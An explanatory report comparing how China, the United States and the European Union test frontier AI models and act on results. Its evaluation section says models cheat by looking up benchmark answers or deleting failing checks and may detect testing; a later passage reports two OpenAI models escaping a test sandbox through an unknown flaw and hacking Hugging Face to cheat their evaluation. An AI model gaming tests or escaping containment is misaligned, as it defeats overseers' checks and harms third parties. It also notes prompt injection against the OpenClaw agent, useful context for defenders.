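# How China, the United States and the European Union Test Frontier AI Models and Act on the Results

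## Government testing of AI models: basic ideas and the three systems in outline

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. The companies that build these models test them, and more recently governments have begun testing them too. The United Kingdom and the United States founded state institutes to do this in 2023, and by late 2026 China, the United States and the European Union each had a system for examining AI models and acting on the results. China requires a safety assessment before a company opens an AI service to the public, and its state institutes also run voluntary benchmarks. The United States relies on agreements with companies and keeps part of its testing secret. EU law requires companies to test their own models, and a regulator can check the work.

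### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test in which someone decides what to measure, gives the model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US but not China. It advises evaluators to decide on the purpose first (for example, comparing models or judging whether one could help a hacker), then define exactly which ability to test, and only then choose tasks and a scoring method. Evaluators who skip those steps tend to measure whatever a computer can score easily, such as answers to a computer security quiz, which do not show whether a model can break into a network.

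A *benchmark* is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same for every model. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each built around a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Its score depends on how far the attack gets, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to running any code on the target. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on this benchmark. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts its score at 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any task, while the strongest models reached it on an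 average of 20.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. ExploitBench is both a capability test and a benchmark, since "benchmark" refers to the form of a test rather than what it measures. The same assessment included a capability test in a different form, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model access to the network and let it work alone. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help. They limited this conclusion to such networks because the simulated one has no defenders, no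 penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it.

A *safeguard test* checks whether a model's refusals and filters hold up against misuse. Testers may ask for harmful help and count the refusals, or they may try "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around the filters. Kimi K3 offers a limited example. When the evaluators told it to write exploits and attack the network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so no jailbreak was needed. The evaluators had system-level safeguards switched off for the closed US models in the comparison to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions have them on. The figures therefore show that Kimi K3 is less capable at hacking than the best US models, but not which of them would be more useful to a criminal with an ordinary account.

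Other kinds of evaluation measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with other tools, such as an internet search. Some evaluators call a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", while others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation".

Test results can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A poor prompt or an unexpected refusal can hide an ability, so evaluators work on *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a model can do. A score can be too high if the training data included the questions, because the model may have learned the answers. Some evaluators therefore keep *held-out tests*, which they never publish. Models also cheat, for example by looking up benchmark answers online or deleting the checks that would fail them. A model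 may also show *evaluation awareness*, recognising that it is being tested and acting differently because of it. Evaluators sometimes catch this in a model's written reasoning, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may have noticed the test even if it never mentions it.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. It recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

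### "Safety", "security" and *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), the word blurs the distinctions between extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. This ambiguity affects the English title of GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard behind China's pre-launch assessment. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translates the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), but notes that the standard's own English title uses "security".

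Context often settles which meaning is intended. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations, and Sheehan thinks they were meant to keep out politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' rights. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for an *anquan* oversight system for AI, in a passage that also dealt with food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. Sheehan is confident that the word did not refer to content there. A single test can also cover more than one sense of the word. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a test that an institute under China's industry ministry began building in July 2026. It is meant to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks.

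English usage has also changed, for political reasons. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, also said that its work would not change. In June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The ten-member network that wrote the evaluation guide was also previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

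An "AI safety test" may therefore check for forbidden political content, leaks of personal data, hacking ability or signs that a model could escape human control. A good result on one of these tests is no evidence that the model would do well on the others.

### Why oversight tightened in 2026

Governments had faced what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early might lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof might leave people exposed. During 2026 the evidence on hacking became hard to ignore. By the time UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had already completed the 32-step network attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were not far behind. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June,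 had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. A developer can add new filters to a model it hosts but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment in July to cheat on their own evaluation. They used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) rated this the most important news of a week in which Washington and Beijing were arguing about whose models the world should use. Disclosures about Anthropic and Meta models followed within weeks. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, concluded in *AI Systems Are Getting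 More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves.

But the tightening was already under way when the Hugging Face breach became public. President Trump had signed the main US order on 2 June, the Chinese institute had announced its benchmark on 13 July, and EU legislators had set the date for their regulator's new powers two years earlier. The break-ins made these measures more urgent and showed that testing a model can itself be dangerous.

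### The three systems in outline

**China.** A company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete *registration* (*bei'an*) with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. The standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets the requirements for the service and the tests used to show that it meets them. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 registered services by the end of February 2026. The regulator can take an unregistered service offline, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Voluntary benchmarks are separate from registration, and state institutes invite companies to take part in them or help write them.

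**United States.** CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*). It also examines Chinese models after their release. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) added a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining the category.

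**European Union.** Under the AI Act, companies must evaluate any general-purpose model that poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and run its own evaluations. According to Stan, the unit responsible for this work had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

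| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Companies before launch; state institutes for voluntary benchmarks | CAISI; security agencies for the classified part | Companies; the AI Office can run its own tests |
| **Which models** | Public services that could sway opinion | Models that companies share; some released foreign models | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
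| **Who writes the test** | Standards body sets the requirements; institutes write benchmarks | Government, partly in secret; universities for some benchmarks | Companies, guided by the Code of Practice |
| **What follows** | No lawful launch without registration | Early government access, if the company agrees | Possible fines, up to 3% of global turnover |
| **What is published** | Names of registered services | Some assessments; the classified work stays secret | Company summaries, where needed |

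### Limits of the comparison

Comparing entries across a row of the table can mislead, because they are often different kinds of thing. China's registration is a condition of entering the market. Its closest counterpart is the EU's legal duty on companies to evaluate their models, since both are mandatory. However, the Chinese duty applies to public-facing services and largely concerns content, while the EU duty applies to the underlying model and involves no approval before release. The United States has no federal counterpart to either, and section 3(c) of the executive order rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance.

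China's voluntary benchmarks are best compared with CAISI's testing agreements, because comparing them with EU law would make China look laxer than it is. Comparing China's 796 registered services with the handful of models CAISI has assessed would wrongly suggest that China tests far more. The 796 are products that cleared a legal check, and many may be nowhere near the frontier, while CAISI looks closely at a few of the strongest models. The AI Office's power to inspect is most like the Chinese internet regulator's authority over services, which includes the power to take them down, whereas officials acting under the US order can only make requests.

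Comparing the three systems by their aims leaves out most of this detail. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a Chinese-led group with foreign contributors, lists together the EU's comprehensive law, China's targeted rules and the US government's memoranda and standards work, and finds that they all seek clearer boundaries and more practical safety requirements. That is fair, but a company could not use it to find out whether it may launch a model next month. The same group scored 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation or in checking compliance. It asks readers not to treat the scores as a ranking.

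## The bodies that run the tests

Only two of the official bodies involved in testing frontier models can compel companies to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a service off the market, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models. The others depend on companies cooperating voluntarily or on another agency adopting their work.

| Body | Answers to | Part in testing | Power over AI companies |
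|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** | Communist Party and central government | Controls registration | Can refuse registration and take services offline |
| **CAICT and the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre** | Industry ministry | Build and run voluntary benchmarks | None |
| **TC260 and its working group WG9** | National standards body | Write safety standards | None directly; the CAC relies on the standards |
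| **China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)** | Unclear | Represents China abroad; does no testing | None |
| **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** | US Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Runs unclassified tests | None; works by agreement |
| **National Security Agency (NSA)** | US Defense Department | Sets and applies the classified threshold | None under the executive order |
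| **Super Intelligence Force** | US president and chief of staff | Coordinates federal AI policy | None announced |
| **AI Office** | European Commission | Checks companies' tests; can run its own | Can demand documents, access and corrections |

### China's regulator, institutes and standards writers

The CAC is a state regulator and also the working office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It has long dealt mainly with online content, which is consistent with the emphasis on content in the assessment it requires. It decides whether a service may register, but companies do the pre-launch testing, and a separate committee writes the standard they test against.

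The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a different job, which is to help Chinese industry grow. Two of its institutes work on testing models. The better known is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the UK and US safety institutes, notes that CAICT also manages a ministry laboratory for AI evaluation and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies and universities. According to the review, companies probably take CAICT's tests because a good score helps them sell their products.

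The ministry's other institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced its benchmark in July 2026, five months after CAICT released the second version of its own.

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), part of the national standards body, drafts China's main AI safety standards, including GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which TC260 has no power to enforce. The standard matters to companies because the CAC relies on it in its registration procedure.

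Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly through a group for emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. At the first meeting, Zhou urged the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the second meeting, in May, drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations, who discussed 16 proposed national standards.

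Zhou, who chairs WG9 and heads Shanghai AI Lab, has often warned about severe AI risks, including loss of control. But the lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. It develops AI and also runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform.

The Beijing AI Safety Institute, whose founding dean is Zeng Yi, is a research body with no regulatory power. Its recent work includes a tool for auditing the security of AI agents.

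### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In late 2024 China still had no single counterpart to the UK and US safety institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* therefore recommended that foreign institutes approach different Chinese bodies for different topics, such as CAICT for evaluations and TC260 for standards.

CnAISDA launched a few months later, in February 2025, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris, and described itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023 prominent Chinese figures took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK, and some signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. This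 made the subject more respectable in Chinese policy circles. After Bletchley, a group of experts who were well connected at home and abroad began creating a body that could talk to the new foreign institutes. They included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Several members evaluate models, but as of mid-2025 the association itself did not, and it showed few signs of taking on other domestic duties. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, although they could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government.

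They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and less because it feared catastrophic risks. They were puzzled that its members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry, which has little connection to AI. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among people whose main concern is safety.

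### Where the Chinese remits overlap

Almost every Chinese body that claims a role in AI safety responded to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions were risky. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published guidance, a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", on the danger of spreading misinformation. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using the agent securely, and CAICT's industry alliance ran security tests on cloud providers. The Beijing institute's auditing tool was also for OpenClaw.

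These efforts partly complemented each other because they covered different dangers and audiences. AI Safety in China predicts that they will speed up work on national standards for agents. But no single agency led the response, and several gave advice on the same product within weeks.

The overlap is clearer among benchmarks. The industry ministry's two institutes each have one, Shanghai AI Lab has OpenCompass, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has FlagEval. A company can choose among them, and good results on one may give customers little idea of how the model would do on another.

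WG9 could bring some order to this. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The industry ministry's second institute has no vice-chair, and it announced its own benchmark less than four months after WG9 was formed. Singer and colleagues argue that spreading CnAISDA's work across institutions suits the leadership, which can draw on all of them without favoring one. The same reasoning may apply to the benchmarks, but outsiders can't be sure whose result counts.

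### CAISI and its move towards the White House

CAISI began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It stayed there when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). Lutnick had described the idea at an awards ceremony that May, saying that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe and that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

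CAISI's official mandate combines testing with promoting US AI. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and looks for backdoors in rival countries' systems. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI in March 2026, starting with the spread of AI through the US economy. The list does not name testing, which presumably falls under another item, the secure deployment of US AI.

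The long title on the mandate page is CAISI's new name. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in 2026. By October the centre had become CAISSI, though its published model assessments carry the older name.

CAISI is small. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million. The administration wants this increase even as it seeks to cut NIST's laboratory funding as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He is sponsoring a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, which would make it harder for a future commerce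 secretary to rename or redirect it.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported his departure, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described CAISI as a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

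White House officials have taken a larger part in running CAISI. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, to co-manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information reported both the invitation and the plan, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

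Members of Congress had already noticed that Cairncross and Kratsios were making decisions. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to them about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14409 brought the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems, into frontier AI testing in June 2026. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, while the NSA has the decisive role in the classified cyber framework. The NSA's director helps set the standard for what counts as a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it.

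On 4 October, President Trump announced a third centre of authority, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others.

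Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. It is not a testing body, and it may matter for testing mainly through Clayton. In late November Clayton was also due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, awaited Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). Cairncross had run that office. If its share in managing CAISI passes to Clayton, the country's intelligence chief will also help oversee the civilian tester.

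### The European AI Office and its outside experts

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no legal independence from it. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, run evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

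The Commission had presented the enforcement team in late July as one that would regulate AI companies globally, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The 36 staff Stan counted in the responsible unit are few for that purpose. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which predicts that until then the Office will act selectively, mostly when someone complains. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

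The AI Act gives the Office two ways to add expertise without hiring staff. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers, can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a risk at EU level. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can also hire contractors, and in 2025 it put out a tender for technical help with AI safety evaluations. Outsiders can provide expertise in fields such as biology or hacking, but staff still have to choose what to test, judge the results and defend any decision in court.

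### How independent the testers are

China's industry ministry wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, and its institutes test their models. CAICT has a further reason to be lenient, because it needs companies to keep returning for tests. Singer and colleagues find the quality and nature of some Chinese institutions' evaluations unclear. But CAICT's closeness to industry gives it expertise and cooperation that a hostile inspector might not get, and a lenient result from CAICT is not enough to put an unsafe product on the market. The CAC controls registration and has no comparable duty to promote the industry. However, it has a strong interest in political control, so its independence from companies offers little assurance about hacking or biological weapons risks if the required tests mostly cover content.

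CAISI has a similar conflict of interest, since the Commerce Department promotes American business and CAISI's own mandate includes promoting American AI. Lutnick argues that companies will volunteer their models to a body that cannot punish them. This has worked insofar as the leading US developers have signed agreements, but it also means CAISI has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

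The White House's growing role adds political pressure. A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The argument is reasonable, because a warning is of little use if nobody with authority hears it. But critics fear that CAISI will tone down warnings about risks ranging from cyberattacks to biological weapons to suit the technology industry, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026). No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but CAISI has no permanent director to resist such pressure and no law of its own to protect it.

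The NSA is under less commercial pressure than a standards agency and knows far more about hacking. It can also use secret attack methods in a test without revealing them to criminals. But outsiders cannot check its work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final say. These centres take no money from the developers and already have secure facilities, but they depend on government sponsors. Several are sponsored by the Defense Department, which also houses the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to find technical errors than to resist the department's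 wishes.

The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the Western bodies, because a company cannot avoid it by withdrawing from an agreement. Its motives are mixed, since the Commission also funds and promotes European AI. Its more immediate problem is that it depends on the companies for knowledge. Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over, since providers partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would improve access. Martino Lena would add a public taxonomy of the providers' choices, so that companies have to disclose them and the Office can compare companies.

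The argument for the European arrangement is that it needs fewer people than a government laboratory would. Companies pay for most of the testing, only a few of them make models with systemic risk, and the threat of an inspection may keep them careful even if inspections are rare. That threat depends on whether the Office can recognise a bad evaluation. With 36 people, it can probably do so for a few models at a time.

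## Which models are tested, when, and with what access

China's registration requirement depends on who will use a model, the US framework depends on how well the model can hack, and EU law depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. These criteria also affect when a tester first sees the model. Officials who regulate public services usually see a model shortly before launch, whereas a company knows before training ends how much computing power it will use.

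### China: services offered to the public

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, set out which services must register. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but Article 17 requires registration only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A 2018 regulation had already used this phrase for forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, along with any other service that gives people a channel for their opinions or could move them to act together. A general chatbot clearly fits that description, but a company whose tool only removes backgrounds from product photographs could argue that its tool does not.

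Under Article 2, companies, universities and research institutes may develop and use generative AI without registering, as long as they do not offer it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it in its own research without the regulator learning of it through registration.

*Business-only use* is less clear, because the Measures have no separate category for it. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff fits the exemption. A developer that sells other firms access through an API (which lets their software send requests to the model) counts as a service provider under Article 22, but whether it must register depends largely on whether the output reaches the public. The operator of an app that calls an already registered model can usually follow a lighter procedure, *dengji*, with the regulator's local office.

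*Downloadable weights* are a bigger gap. The Measures regulate services and contain no rule on publishing a model's trained parameters. A developer does not have to register just to post weights online, but it does if it also runs a public chatbot on the same model. Anyone who builds a public service on downloaded weights has to register that service. Under TC260's basic requirements of February 2024, the forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025, providers building on another company's foundation model also had to use a registered one. This gave some developers of open-weight models a reason to register, but it did not restrict downloads.

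The company tests its own service before launch, or pays someone else to, so the regulator mostly sees the test paperwork and the service's answers. It can ask for more in an inspection. Article 19 obliges providers to explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and to give "necessary" technical and data support. The article does not mention weights or source code. An inspector could probably interpret "necessary" to include them, but a company could reasonably object.

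CAICT runs its voluntary tests in batches, so a developer can choose which product to enter and wait for a later batch if the timing is bad.

### The US executive order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up its testing provisions. The text in the Federal Register lays out this process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities.
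2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final decision, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

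The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so the public launch may come later. The order sets 30 days as a maximum but sets no minimum, so a company could offer the government three days and still comply with its wording. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, so CAISI's parent department can give its views but has no say in the final decision.

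A developer cannot work out for itself whether its model qualifies, because the threshold is secret and the government shares it only "as appropriate". The process is also voluntary, so the government may never measure a model if its developer does not ask. The Congressional Research Service warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from attack exercises. Collecting these details in federal systems could also make those systems a target for hackers.

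### The framework of August 2026

The order calls the working procedure for the steps above a voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. The official replied that the government does not need to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

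Staff went through the document with companies the next day. Axios reported in September that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

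The government asked for models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for measurement because a half-trained model may score well below the finished product. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it.

Leaving out open models is a larger decision, and the order did not require it. According to Axios' sources, the framework also bars any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. That protection is compatible with testing before release, when testing is most useful because the developer can't withdraw an open model afterwards. But the exclusion does spare developers of open models, many of them small, a review that might delay their releases.

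The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and much about it remains unknown. In September, industry sources still could not tell Axios how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or what counted as a covered model. One said the government more or less expected developers to know a frontier model when they were making it. The document had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though the Hugging Face breach had happened before it was completed. An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that would affect testers such as UK AISI.

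Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described fears that companies outside the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about the process. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that critics also worry Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The government has some reason to focus on the leading laboratories, since a test for the most capable models will rarely apply to anyone else, but smaller companies that are catching up cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

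It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the administration had already put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A company deciding whether to share its next model will remember those cases, whatever the order's text rules out. Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six AI firms signed a further voluntary accord with Trump in late September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

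### The NSA director's double role

Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The objection depends on one sentence of section 3(a), which has the agencies "determine the threshold" and gives "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this covers only the threshold, but no other sentence says who decides on individual models, so the director presumably does that too. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. They could catch a mistake, but they have no veto, and all of them work for the same administration.

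In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already work with the agencies involved. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them.

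An extra assessor requires time and resources. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, facilities and staff. That argument is more convincing for money than for time. If the assessor's work has to fit into the 30 days, even a week spent handing over the model and checking the first results would take up a large share of the period. The order allows the assessor to avoid this by starting while the model is still in development, but the government has asked for nearly finished models. Giving another organisation access also adds another place from which someone could steal the model.

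Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a power company can't now tell whether it might qualify for early access. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the secret benchmark, so this part of the proposal looks easier to adopt.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

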